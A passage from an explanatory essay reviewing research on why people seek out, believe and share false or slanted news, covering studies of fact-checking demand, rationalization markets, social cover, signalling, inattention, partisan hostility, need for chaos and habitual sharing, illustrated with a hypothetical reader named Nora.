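The product of the last two factors is the probability that the reader would have received a false but agreeable story. The checks replace that story with the truth, so the reader gains α and loses β. This leaves a moderate whose α is larger better off and a committed partisan whose β is larger worse off. When the newsletter drew on an outlet from the other side, readers faced no such trade-off, because the checks would remove errors they didn't want anyway. In that case, fact-checking increased demand among all groups, as the model predicts.

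More than 90 per cent of respondents had at least some trust in the researchers' ability to check MSNBC stories, so strong liberals' decision to turn down the checks seems to reflect their tastes more than a suspicion that the checkers were hostile.

*The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024), which replaces the paper about the *New York Times*, compares the two motives most directly. In the earlier experiment, only the treated group learned how the *Times* had covered the report, so the others may have wanted an article partly out of curiosity. The new experiment used the *Boston Herald*, which had published both one-sided and balanced articles about the same policies. Most participants had no firm opinion of the paper. Every participant read a description of either a one-sided or a balanced article and could then sign up for a newsletter of *Herald* stories.

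If readers care only about accuracy, one-sided reporting should put off everyone. If they care only about confirmation, a slant towards their own side should attract them. Compared with balanced reporting, sign-ups changed as follows:

| Voters | Slant of the article | Change in sign-ups | If only accuracy mattered | If only confirmation mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | right | +0.5 points (not significant) | fall | rise |
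| Trump | left | −5.2 points | fall | fall |
| Biden | right | −8.6 points | fall | fall |
| Biden | left | −2.6 points (not significant) | fall | rise |

About 18 to 19 per cent of people signed up after reading about balanced coverage, so the falls of 5.2 and 8.6 points are large. Neither the desire for accuracy nor the desire for confirmation explains all the results in the table. A slant towards the other side made people less likely to sign up, but a slant towards their own side had no clear effect either way. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the two motives mattered about equally.

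This result is hard to explain by trust alone. Trump voters who learned of the right-wing slant rated the newsletter as less accurate, and so did Biden voters who learned of the left-wing one. They recognized the fault in their own side's news, yet most of those who would have signed up without knowing about it still did. But the experiment made the fault unusually easy to see, because participants saw both figures and knew which one the paper had dropped. Nora has no list of what her hospital page leaves out. In ordinary reading, sincere trust probably explains more of people's choices than it could in this experiment.

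### What clicks reveal about preferences

All this concerns what people choose when researchers control the alternatives. Outside experiments, people often infer readers' preferences from clicks and shares. In *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (2021; published in PNAS in 2024), Stewart, Arechar and colleagues object that a false story can draw more clicks than a true one even if readers prefer the truth, because publishers choose when to run each kind.

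Their model is a repeated game. A publisher releases a true or false story, readers engage with it or ignore it, and the publisher chooses the next story based on their response. The probability that the next story is true is α + γk after a true story and β + θk after a false one, where k is the share of readers who engaged. (These letters are unrelated to those in the fact-checking model.) A publisher who wants to spread falsehoods makes γ and θ negative, so that more engagement leads to more false stories. When fewer readers engage, the publisher runs more true stories to win them back.

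For example, suppose a site has busy weeks, when 300 people open each story, true or false, and quiet weeks, when 100 do. In a busy week it runs eight false stories and two true ones, and in a quiet week it runs two false and eight true. Over the two weeks, false stories average 260 readers and true ones 140. An analyst who saw only these averages would wrongly conclude that the audience prefers false stories.

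Attentive readers would notice the pattern and engage less with the false stories. In the simulations, moderately inattentive readers did not, even though they gained only from true stories. Stewart and colleagues add that a publisher with no agenda can also end up spreading falsehoods. If it wrongly assumes that readers like them and publishes more of them whenever engagement rises, its engagement figures will seem to confirm the assumption.

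In one of three studies, 1,000 Americans rated how accurate headlines seemed. The headlines came from the 25 most recent stories on each of 20 misinformation sites and 20 mainstream sites. Stories with more accurate-looking headlines drew more Facebook engagement on mainstream sites but less on misinformation sites, as the model predicts. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.13 for mainstream sites and −0.11 for misinformation sites.

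The other two studies asked people what they would like to read. A group of 511 Americans, 124 of whom said they regularly used misinformation sites, were much more willing to click on and share headlines they considered accurate. Users of misinformation sites showed this preference at least as strongly as the others. So did 119 people recruited through Twitter advertisements aimed at users who had engaged with such sites. The preference also held when professional fact-checkers, rather than the participants, judged which headlines were true.

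This is good evidence that people who visit misinformation sites don't want falsehoods as such, but weaker evidence against a preference for content that confirms their beliefs. If Nora believes any claim that makes hospitals look bad and also enjoys reading such claims, she will say she wants to click on the headlines she considers accurate, just as she would if she cared only about accuracy.

The Facebook result also has an explanation that doesn't depend on publishers' strategies. The people who rated the headlines were not the people who engaged with them. A story that seems absurd to the average American may seem plausible to a regular reader of the site, who may share it for that reason. None of the three studies observed publishers changing their output in response to engagement, a step the model depends on. The objection is still logically sound. The popularity of a false story does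 not by itself show that its readers prefer false stories, or even agreeable ones.

### When rewards for accuracy help

The two motives call for different remedies. A reward for accuracy can counter a taste for confirmation because readers lose some of the reward when they choose pleasant content over accurate content. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, the reward would work like an increase in χ, the reader's dislike of slant. If χ triples from 1 to 3 while φ, her taste for confirmation, stays at 1, the weight given to her belief in the slanting of her news falls from a half to a quarter.

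A reward can't correct a sincere misjudgement in the same way. A reader who thinks an agreeing source is 62 per cent likely to be perfect, and a disagreeing one 29 per cent, already chooses the one she considers more accurate. A larger reward for being right gives her more reason to choose it. Thaler's participants had money at stake and still trusted welcome messages too much. He paid everyone, however, so we don't know whether the gap would have been wider without the bonus. Bonuses for raters who judge AI answers would have the same limit.

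Suppose someone offers Nora $100 to pick the more accurate of the two vaccine articles. If she was reading about hidden deaths for the satisfaction of it, she may well switch to the article about the trial. But if she trusts the hospital page, she will choose it again and expect to be paid. Money might still help if it prompted people to check, which Park's diarists rarely did before calling something false. Otherwise, a trusting reader needs evidence about the source that doesn't depend on what she already believes, such as a record of which of its past claims turned out to be true.

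## False content as justification for what people want to believe

Money can change which article Nora picks, but it can't make her believe what the article says. Wanting to believe it isn't enough either. If she wants to believe that the vaccine is dangerous so that she needn't feel guilty about skipping it, she still needs something that seems to show it is dangerous. This limit is central to *The marketplace of rationalizations* (Williams, 2022), which argues that people who want to hold a belief need reasons for it, and that others can earn money and standing by supplying them.

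### Why a wanted belief needs reasons

True beliefs are usually more useful than false ones because people act on them. But Williams starts from the premise that beliefs also have benefits that don't depend on their truth. Some are personal, as when a drug addict who denies having a problem doesn't have to face giving up the drug. Others are social, since a belief can show loyalty to a group or make someone a more convincing advocate for her own interests.

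Despite these benefits, a false belief can also harm the person who holds it. The harm is small when the belief concerns something the person can hardly influence, such as a war abroad. Nora's case fits the theory less well, because if she is wrong about the vaccine she may catch the disease.

The next premise is that nobody can believe at will. No sum of money could make you believe, on the spot, that the moon is made of cheese. Williams infers a "rationalization constraint": people can adopt a belief they want to hold only if they can find reasons to think it is true. "The hospital hid several deaths" could be such a reason, but "I would feel less guilty" could not.

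Philosophers often use "rationalization" for something a person does. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes it as occurring when something like self-interest makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases her thinking about it. Williams uses the word for the information that supports the wanted belief, so one person can produce a rationalization and another can use it.

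The main support for the constraint comes from research on motivated reasoning, which is reasoning biased by a wish for a particular conclusion. The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed this research in 1990. Williams quotes her as saying that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only to the extent that they can construct "seemingly reasonable justifications". For example, people overrate themselves less on traits that have a clear standard, so it is easier to believe you are an unusually good friend than an unusually fast runner. Voters also give up a favoured opinion once the evidence against it becomes overwhelming.

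This constraint is loose, however. Mercier points out in *Not Born Yesterday* that people who have already made up their minds need to check a justification only superficially, so the reason has to look like evidence to Nora but can be weak.

### A market for reasons

A man who wants to believe he doesn't drink too much has to find his own excuses. But when millions of people want to believe their party deserves to win, some writers and broadcasters will find it worthwhile to supply the arguments. Williams compares this to food, which everybody eats but few people produce. These shared wishes come mostly from attachment to groups, such as parties, nations and religions.

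Neither consumers nor producers need to see the exchange this way. Consumers think they are looking for the truth, so they would have no use for something labelled as an excuse. Producers therefore present themselves as impartial, and many may sincerely think they are.

The product need not be false. A claim that Nora knows is false can't justify anything to her, and a fabrication always risks exposure. A skilled producer works more like a defence lawyer, who selects and arranges true facts to favour a client. Williams cites a study by Riccardo Puglisi and James Snyder, which found that newspapers with mainly Democratic readers gave more coverage to Republican politicians' scandals, while those with mainly Republican readers gave more coverage to Democratic politicians' scandals.

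A good argument is hard to sell because anyone who has heard it can repeat it for free. Producers get around this by building a reputation as a reliable source of such arguments. Their audiences then reward them with subscriptions, attention that the producers can sell to advertisers, or admiration. Admiration helps explain why so many people write long partisan posts without earning money.

Demand for justifications rises when a belief people want to hold is threatened. If a large trial finds the vaccine safe, Nora and her friends need an answer, and whoever offers the first convincing one will gain followers. Williams expects this competition to favour confident advocates over people who admit doubt. One of his examples is American cable news. Fox News, which catered to conservatives, increased its regular audience by about half between 2000 and 2004, while other cable news providers didn't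 grow. In 2006 MSNBC dropped its centrist approach and began catering to liberals.

This history shows that media companies follow their audiences, but not what the audiences want. People who trust sources that agree with them would produce much the same market. Williams replies that partisans don't defend all their opinions equally. Republican voters largely accepted their party's reversal on trade under Donald Trump, while right-wing media went on explaining why the Democrats were a threat. This suggests that the audience wanted support for its loyalties more than for its policy opinions. But these voters may have changed their minds about trade because they trusted Trump, which would require no wish for rationalizations.

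Williams calls the article "both verbal and speculative". It contains no mathematical model, and it uses political media to illustrate the theory rather than to test it. He suggests that the constraint exists because it keeps people able to defend their beliefs in arguments, but he describes this explanation as merely a conjecture.

### Reasons people make for themselves

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017) that people tend to accept or dismiss evidence according to the beliefs that prevail in their group, which he calls identity-protective cognition. Suppliers play a smaller part in this account because people can make their own rationalizations from whatever evidence they meet.

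In an experiment reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed participants a small table of results and asked whether a treatment worked. In an invented example, 200 patients who used a skin cream got better and 100 got worse, while 100 patients without the cream got better and 20 got worse. Only 67 per cent of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 83 per cent of the others, but the cream looks effective because 200 is the largest number in the table.

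When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers got the answer right more often, whatever their politics. Other participants saw a table about whether a law allowing people to carry concealed guns had raised or lowered crime. In that group, people who were good with numbers did better only when the correct answer suited their political side. In Kahan's view, those who got the answer wrong had misled themselves, because nobody had misled them about the figures in the table.

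If this result holds outside the experiment, skilled reasoners should need suppliers least because they can find a flaw in an unwelcome study themselves, while Nora may need someone to find it for her.

In a talk published as the Cultural Cognition Project's *“Fake news”–enh. “Alternative Facts presidency”–watch out!*, Kahan applied the idea to fake news. He argued that the fabricated stories of the 2016 election attracted only people already disposed to believe them, and so had no effect on opinion. He attributed that disposition to messages that turn a factual question into a test of loyalty by portraying people on one side of it as stupid or evil. In one of his studies, stories that linked the Zika virus to global warming or illegal immigration could divide groups that had largely agreed about its dangers. He feared that a president could create such divisions on many more subjects. On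 this account, which he offered as informed conjecture, false content can do great harm by creating the demand for reasons, even if the stories that later meet that demand persuade nobody.

Mercier's account differs from Williams's in the order of events. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber) proposes that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments, and that it often does little to improve people's own beliefs and decisions. Altay and Mercier (2020) take a similar view of rationalizations in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*. On this view, Nora decides against the vaccine and then looks for a reason, because other people will ask for one. Mercier therefore expects a market for justifications only where people think others may disapprove of their decisions, as when they refuse a vaccine but not usually when they refuse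 dessert.

For Williams, then, Nora needs the post to believe, while for Mercier she needs it to answer her husband. But the need to answer him can also affect what she does. Altay and Mercier accept that rationalizations influence behaviour because other people hold us accountable.

### Do the reasons cause the belief?

The rationalization constraint is hard to reconcile with the view that false content has little effect. If Nora can't believe that the vaccine is dangerous without a reason, and the post supplies that reason, then the post helps to cause her belief, even if she already wanted to believe it.

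The best reply is that Nora needs a reason, but she could get a different one from another source. Williams notes that anyone can start a blog or a YouTube channel, so new suppliers can easily enter the market. Two findings discussed earlier also fit this reply. Parler's users moved to similar sites when it went offline, and people who refuse vaccines have given very different reasons in different countries.

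Some invented numbers show how far the reply goes. Suppose each excuse on offer has a 30 per cent chance of satisfying Nora, independently of the others. With n excuses, the chance that at least one satisfies her is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

| Excuses on offer | Chance that at least one satisfies her |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing one excuse makes almost no difference when there are ten, but it lowers the chance by 21 points when there are two. If nobody supplied any excuses, Nora could not hold the belief unless she made up a reason herself. The reply therefore supports the claim that a single post or supplier has a small effect, but it doesn't show that all of them together do.

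The excuses may not be independent either. If five of the ten rest on the same story about the hospital, convincingly refuting it would remove all five. Substitutes may also be worse than the original. Williams himself says that effective rationalizations are often very hard to produce, and that people look for a source with a good reputation, which takes time to build. The more this is true, the more it matters when a trusted source disappears.

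Another way to defend the small-effect claim is to separate belief from behaviour. Nora's distrust of doctors might keep her from the clinic whether or not she believes the story about the deaths. In that case, the post helps cause her belief but not her refusal.

Williams doesn't hold the strong version of the small-effect claim. In a short restatement of the theory, he argues that most people see little misinformation, and that correcting it often does little to change their behaviour. But he uses "misinformation" mainly for outright falsehoods, and he thinks rationalizations seldom take that form. In the Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, he says that rationalization markets can entrench people's beliefs, radicalize them over time and reach people outside the original audience. His position is consistent, but if misinformation also includes misleading content,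 it amounts to giving up the small-effect claim for much of what people call misinformation.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to take a reason away from some people but not others, then follow what both groups believe and do. Suppose someone convinces Nora that the hospital hid nothing. If she soon finds another story and still refuses the vaccine, substitutes are plentiful. If she finds no other story and refuses anyway, she never needed a reason to refuse. If she gets vaccinated, the post had contributed to her refusal. Researchers would also need to compare losing one reason with losing many, because the reply predicts a small effect only when people lose one.

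Williams cites a 2020 study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which partisans who accepted a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured their party went on supporting the party as much as before. He takes this as a sign that they had used the claim to justify a conclusion they already held. But a voter with twenty sincere reasons for supporting a party would also go on supporting it after losing one of them.

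### Reasons as social cover

It is easier to test whether reasons affect what people say in public. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023), in *Justifying Dissent*, studied opinions that people may hold privately but hesitate to express. In their model, a person speaks out if

β(w + t) > S

Here w is how much good she thinks a policy would do, and t is her personal taste for it, which may reflect something her audience condemns, such as racial prejudice. The number β measures how much she values speaking her mind, and S is the social penalty she faces, which rises with the audience's estimate of t.

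A study that supports the policy can persuade her, which raises w. If her audience knows she has read it, it can also give them an explanation for her opinion other than prejudice, which lowers S. Suppose, for illustration, that β, w and t are all 1 and S is 3. She stays silent, because 2 is less than 3. If she reads the study privately and w rises to 1.5, she still stays silent. If her audience also knows she read it and S falls to 2, she speaks. Other people with mild views will then speak too, which makes speaking out a weaker sign of prejudice and lowers S further.

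To isolate this second effect, which they call social cover, Bursztyn and colleagues recruited Americans who were mostly Democrats. The participants read a *Washington Post* article by a Princeton criminologist arguing that more police on the streets means less violent crime. Those who then chose to join a campaign against defunding the police saw the article again, and the researchers asked them to schedule a tweet about the campaign. One version of the tweet said that they had seen the article before joining, and the other said that they had seen it after joining, so it could not have been their reason. Both versions were true, and both linked to the article.

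Of the 1,058 people who reached this stage in two rounds of the experiment, 55 per cent scheduled the "after" tweet and 66 per cent the "before" tweet. The researchers had told them that the tweets would go out once people in every US county had taken part, but recruited too few people for that to happen.

Other participants then judged someone who had scheduled one of the tweets. They guessed whether this person had donated to the NAACP, a Black civil rights organization, and could deny the person a $1 bonus. The researchers also ran both experiments with a different opinion. Republicans and independents could tweet in favour of deporting all illegal Mexican immigrants, citing a clip in which the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson linked illegal immigration to violent crime. Democrats and independents judged them, guessing whether they had donated to a charity for children at the border.

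| | Article or clip seen after joining | Seen before joining |
|---|---|---|
| **Against defunding the police** | | |
| Scheduled the tweet | 55% | 66% |
| Judges who thought the person had donated | 27% | 35% |
| Judges who denied the bonus | 47% | 40% |
| **For deportation** | | |
| Scheduled the tweet | 47% | 64% |
| Judges who thought the person had donated | 9% | 13% |
| Judges who denied the bonus | 80% | 74% |

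The wording itself doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with tweets about saving the Amazon rainforest and abolishing daylight saving time, which few people would condemn, whether the tweet said "before" or "after" made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that a reason can change what people say in public without changing what they think. It doesn't test the rationalization constraint, because everyone who scheduled a tweet had already agreed with the campaign in private. The results also show that many people need no cover. More than half of the Democrats' group scheduled the "after" tweet, and the figures imply that about one in six of the "before" tweets depended on the cover, compared with about one in four for the deportation tweet.

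The experiments also bear on whether one reason can easily replace another. When the police tweet left out the author's position at Princeton and the reference to scientific evidence, the cover reduced the share of judges who denied the bonus by 2 percentage points, compared with 7 when the tweet included both. The samples were too small to establish that the two effects differ, but the result suggests that a weaker reason gives less protection.

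Bursztyn and colleagues didn't test fabricated stories, but they expect them to work the same way. A false story that could plausibly persuade a few people gives cover to many others who already held the opinion and kept it to themselves. The cover depends on where people could have come across the story. If everyone knows that only people who hate doctors read Nora's hospital page, citing it will confirm that she hates doctors. If the same story appears on the evening news, she can say she happened to see it there.

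## Sharing false content to show where one stands

Sharing a story that only people who hate doctors would read is a good way to show where one stands, even though the story makes a poor excuse. If Nora wants her friends to know how angry she is with the hospital, she can post the story about the hidden deaths, and it hardly matters whether anyone believes it.

Sharing is expressive when people do it to show an audience their loyalty, hostility or mood. Nora could post the same story for other reasons. She might be lying, because she thinks it is false and wants her neighbours to believe it. She might be joking to make her friends laugh, or warning her sister because she thinks the story might be true. Or she might share it without thinking, as she does with most of what she sees.

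One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would make the post pointless. A lie is pointless if nobody believes it, a warning if Nora learns that the hospital hid nothing, and an expressive post if nobody can see who posted it. Motives can also mix. Nora may want both to warn her sister and to criticize the hospital.

### Why an implausible claim can be a good signal

In economics and biology, a signal is something one party does that lets others infer a quality they can't observe directly. In *A tribal mind*, the philosopher Eric Funkhouser (2020) argues that some beliefs, such as climate change denial and religious belief, signal group identity or commitment. Other people notice the belief and treat the believer better for it.

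In a summary of his book project, *The Signaling Mind*, Funkhouser describes such people's beliefs as both genuine beliefs and literal signals. That complicates the expression claim, which contrasts showing an attitude with holding a sincere belief. Nora could believe the story and still post it mainly to show whose side she is on.

An implausible claim can signal commitment better than a safe one. Suppose half the members of an online group are committed to fighting a hospital and the other half are merely curious, and that 90 per cent of the committed members and 80 per cent of the curious ones would post "hospitals sometimes make mistakes". The chance that someone who posts it is committed is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent, so readers learn almost nothing from the post. If 30 per cent of the committed members and 2 per cent of the curious ones would post that the hospital is murdering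 patients, the chance that someone who posts this is committed is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.02), or 94 per cent.

The difference between 30 and 2 per cent arises because anyone who accuses a hospital of murder will lose the respect of some colleagues and relatives. A committed member minds this less and values the group's approval more, so posting is worthwhile for her but not for a curious member. This reasoning resembles an older idea about rituals. Joseph Henrich notes that researchers have long linked displays that seem to demand sacrifice, such as firewalking and ritual scarification, with deep commitment to a group's ideology.

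The argument applies only when the audience doesn't yet know where the sharer stands and sharing carries a risk that others would be unwilling to take. When Nora forwards the post to a few friends who already hate the hospital, she tells them nothing new and risks nothing, so she isn't proving her commitment, though she may still be venting.

Sacha Altay, Anne-Sophie Hacquin and Hugo Mercier studied how sharing fake news affects a source's reputation in *Why do so few people share fake news? It hurts their reputation* (2020). In four experiments with 3,656 participants, people trusted a source less after it shared a single fake story among real ones, even when the story suited their politics. This loss of trust was larger than the gain from sharing one real story among fake ones. Most participants also said they would have to be paid to share a fake story, and more of them said so when their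 reputation was at stake.

The signalling argument requires a penalty of this kind, because everyone would send the signal if it carried none. But it also requires the sharer's own side to reward her, and these participants lost trust even in sources that shared stories they liked. Both can be true if people distinguish between a reliable source and a loyal ally. Nora's friends might trust her news less after the murder post but feel surer that she would stand by them. The experiments measured only trust in the source, so they did not test whether a sharer's own side rewards her for loyalty.

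### Not thinking about accuracy

Inattention may be a simpler explanation for much of the false content people share. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues argue that most people want to share only accurate news but often don't think about accuracy when they decide what to share.

In one experiment, some participants judged whether headlines were accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing them. One false headline claimed that over 500 members of a "migrant caravan" had been caught with suicide vests. Among Republicans, 16 per cent of those asked about accuracy thought the headline was accurate, but 51 per cent of those asked about sharing said they would consider sharing it.

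Expressive sharing would explain that difference just as well as inattention. Pennycook and colleagues therefore asked another group to rate the accuracy of each headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. This cut the sharing of false headlines by 51 per cent, a reduction they attribute to inattention. Another 33 per cent of the original sharing came from people who mistakenly thought the headline was accurate, and the remaining 16 per cent came from people who knew it wasn't.

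The 51 per cent may be too high, because people who have just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to admit they would share it, even if they would happily post it among friends. The 16 per cent does not cover all expressive sharing, because it leaves out people like Funkhouser's believers, who show their loyalty by sharing stories they think are true.

A field experiment on Twitter avoids some of these problems. Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites, and asked them to rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline. Over the next day, these users shared news from somewhat more reliable sources. They were posting to their own followers as usual, so they were less likely to be acting out of embarrassment in front of a researcher. The effect was small, but it is hard to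 explain if people share such links only to show where they stand.

### Sharing to attack the other side

In *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*, Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) studied people's actual tweets and reached a different conclusion. They surveyed about 2,300 American Twitter users in the winter of 2018–2019 and, with permission, collected 2.7 million of their tweets. Of these, 85,344 linked to national news sites, including 3,269 that linked to sites with a history of publishing fake news.

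People who disliked the opposing party shared the most fake news, especially Republicans who disliked Democrats. Political knowledge and reflective reasoning made little difference. This hostility also predicted how much mainstream news people shared, which suggests that they wanted material to use against the other party and didn't much mind whether it was true.

In Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, three of the researchers use this idea to explain why Republicans shared more fake news than Democrats. They compared the tone of over 500,000 headlines across outlets. Centrist and pro-Democratic outlets portrayed Republican politicians more negatively than Democratic ones, while mainstream pro-Republican outlets were equally negative about both. Only pro-Republican fake news sites were consistently harsher on Democrats. Democrats who wanted to attack Republicans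 could therefore find plenty of material in ordinary newspapers, but Republicans who wanted to attack Democrats had to look elsewhere. On this account, both groups have similar demand for such material, and the difference in supply leads Republicans to share more that is false.

The researchers caution that the headlines date from Donald Trump's presidency, when events themselves may have produced more bad news about Republicans. Osmundsen also told PsyPost that the data are correlational and come from one platform in one country, so the team was reluctant to make strong causal claims.

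The study measured how reflective people generally are, not whether they were thinking about accuracy when they tweeted, so it is weaker evidence against inattention than it first appears. The two explanations are also compatible. If people forget to ask whether a story is true, something else must be holding their attention, and the story's usefulness against their opponents is an obvious candidate. But if someone knows that a useful story is false, Pennycook's account implies that she will usually not share it, while the hostility account implies that she may well share it.

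### Sharing to cause disorder

Some people spread hostile stories about both parties, which partisan loyalty can't explain. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, attribute this to a wish to tear down the existing order and gain status in the process. They measured this "need for chaos" by how strongly people agreed with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Most people scored low, with an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

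The research consists of eight American surveys with 10,921 participants in total. In five of them, people said whether they believed rumours that had actually circulated and whether they might share them. One rumour was that Barack Obama was running a "shadow government" against Trump, and another was that a Republican tax bill had stopped Medicare from covering cancer treatment. When people scored one standard deviation higher on the need for chaos, their intention to share such rumours was higher by about 10 per cent of the scale, and their belief in them by about 7 per cent. This held for rumours about either party, including the person's own.

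Petersen and colleagues also asked people to pick the rumours they were most motivated to share and explain why. People with a greater need for chaos were more likely to say that the rumours would help mobilize others against groups they disliked, or would amuse their friends. They were less likely to say that the rumours came closest to the truth. This pattern fits expressive sharing, but each difference was only 3 or 4 per cent of the scale per standard deviation of need for chaos. People with a greater need for chaos were also more likely to believe the rumours, so many of them may have been sharing what they took to be true.

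PsyPost reports that a separate team, Christina Farhart and colleagues, also linked the need for chaos to a greater inclination to share conspiracy theories.

In *Who knowingly shares false political information online?*, Littrell and colleagues (2023) report a survey of 2,001 Americans conducted in May and June 2022. Fourteen per cent agreed that they shared political information on social media "even though I believe it may be false". The need for chaos was the strongest positive predictor of agreement, while party and ideology were not significantly associated with it.

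The 14 per cent figure is a proportion of people, while Pennycook's 16 per cent is a proportion of the false headlines that people chose to share, so the two cannot be compared directly. The phrase "may be false" also covers more than knowing deceit. If Nora forwards the story to her sister with the note "not sure about this, but be careful", she could honestly agree with the statement.

Another reason for caution is that some respondents may agree with almost anything. The people who admitted sharing falsehoods also tended to say they wanted to run for office, had volunteered in elections and felt warmly towards Vladimir Putin. They were slightly warmer than average towards both Trump and Joe Biden. Some people may combine these traits, but anyone who clicked "agree" and chose high ratings without reading would produce the same pattern. Petersen and colleagues guarded against this in some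 of their surveys by including statements that people with a need for chaos should reject.

Littrell and colleagues suspect the true figure is, if anything, higher, because some people who knowingly share falsehoods would deny it. They also point out that in other surveys, similar proportions of people admit to lying or misleading others. But those surveys could have the same fault, so the 14 per cent figure is best read as a rough sign that a minority of people share political claims they doubt.

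### Sharing out of habit

In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (2023), Ceylan, Anderson and Wood argue that many people share without any goal in mind. Likes and comments reward them for sharing until seeing a post is enough to trigger it. In four studies, 2,476 participants chose which of 16 headlines they would share on Facebook and rated how automatic their sharing was, for example whether they did it "without thinking". The most habitual 15 per cent were responsible for 30 to 40 per cent of the false headlines shared.

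People with strong sharing habits shared more true headlines as well as more false ones, so they were not necessarily less selective. In the second study, which had 839 participants, Ceylan and colleagues estimate that people with strong habits shared 42 per cent of true headlines and 26 per cent of false ones, while people with weak habits shared 13 per cent and 3 per cent. The difference between true and false is larger for people with strong habits in percentage points (16 against 10), but larger for people with weak habits as a ratio. Ceylan and colleagues used a measure based on ratios and concluded that habitual sharers were less discerning.

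Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, from a project that checks published psychology studies, shows how this measure can mislead. Imagine two people who each see eight true and eight false headlines:

| | True headlines shared | False headlines shared | Correct decisions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent sharer | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 9 of 16 | 1.67 |
| Infrequent sharer | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 9 of 16 | 2.33 |

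The odds ratio divides the odds of sharing a true headline by the odds of sharing a false one. It is (5/3)/(4/4), or about 1.7, for the frequent sharer and (2/6)/(1/7), or about 2.3, for the infrequent sharer. The infrequent sharer therefore looks more discerning, although both made nine correct decisions, counting each true headline shared and each false one not shared.

Transparent Replications counted correct decisions in the real data and found an expected difference of only 3.6 percentage points between people with the lowest and highest possible habit scores. Careless participants could account for part of that difference, because the study had no checks for them. Someone who answered at random would score higher on habit than most participants did and would share true and false headlines alike. Ceylan and colleagues reject most of the criticism and say they have replicated the findings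 many times, including in later studies with attention checks.

Habit is a good explanation of why a few people share so much, but the evidence that it makes them indifferent to what they share is weaker. In the third study, people with strong habits shared an estimated 45 per cent of headlines that agreed with their politics and 16 per cent of those that didn't, so even their automatic sharing mostly favoured their own side.

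### Reminders, rewards and audiences

The explanations differ in what they predict when people think about accuracy, earn something for it or know that their own side is watching:

| Why people share false stories | If reminded of accuracy | If paid for accuracy | If their own side is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | They share fewer | Little change beyond the effect of a reminder | Little change, unless the audience distracts them |
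| Partisan hostility | Little change | They share fewer if the pay is worth more than the attack | They share more attacks on the other side |
| Need for chaos | Little change | They share fewer if the pay is worth more than the disruption | Little change, since they attack both sides |
| Habit | Little change | Little change at first, then new habits | Little change |
| Signalling | Little change | They share fewer if the pay is worth more than the standing they gain | They share more |

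Reminders have received the most study, and they help. Ceylan and colleagues compare an original experiment by Pennycook's team, in which a reminder made people 2.8 times as discerning, with a replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues, in which it made them 1.4 times as discerning. The improvement was small in both experiments. People who received the reminder scored 0.14 for discernment each time, and the ratios differ because people without it scored 0.05 in the original and 0.10 in the replication.

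Pennycook and David Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments by their own group, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*. Reminders about accuracy reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10 per cent compared with no reminder. If 40 in 100 people would otherwise have shared a false headline, about 36 would share it after a reminder.

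Inattention therefore accounts for some false sharing, but a single reminder reduced it by only a tenth, so other motives could explain much of the rest. The remaining nine tenths isn't necessarily all deliberate, because some people sincerely believe what they share and others may forget the reminder after a few headlines. Forgetting would help to explain why rating every headline had a much larger effect in Pennycook's experiment.

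Ceylan and colleagues' own estimates suggest that thinking about accuracy deters habitual sharers, although they also claim that it doesn't. Among people with strong habits, those who rated the headlines for accuracy first shared 22 per cent of the false ones, compared with 30 per cent for those who didn't, and both groups shared 42 per cent of the true ones. Transparent Replications warns that these estimates differ considerably from the raw data, but the estimates still don't support the claim that reminders fail for this group.

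The evidence on payment comes mainly from Ceylan's fourth study, which has fewer problems than the others. For 80 headlines, some of the 601 participants earned points towards a $20 lottery whenever they shared a true headline or left out a false one. Others earned points for doing the opposite, and a third group earned nothing. Everyone then chose among 16 new headlines without rewards:

| Earlier rewards | True headlines shared | False headlines shared |
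|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| None | 40% | 24% |
| For misinformation | 54% | 33% |

For at least a few minutes after the rewards for accuracy ended, people who had earned them shared more true headlines than people who had earned nothing, but just as many false ones. A platform that copied this scheme might make false stories a smaller share of what people post without reducing their number. The result fits the habit account, though participants may also have kept sharing more true headlines because they had learned what the researchers wanted.

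The expressive accounts do better on the remaining test, which is whether sharing depends on the audience. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) reports a field study of 1,308 Twitter users and two online experiments with 1,735 and 1,637 participants. It concludes that people share more partisan news when they think their audience agrees with them politically. Inattention and habit alone don't predict this. But partisan news can be true, and a wish to please friends is enough to explain the result, without anyone making a sacrifice to prove loyalty. The more specific claim that people choose stories because they are implausible remains plausible but has not been tested directly.

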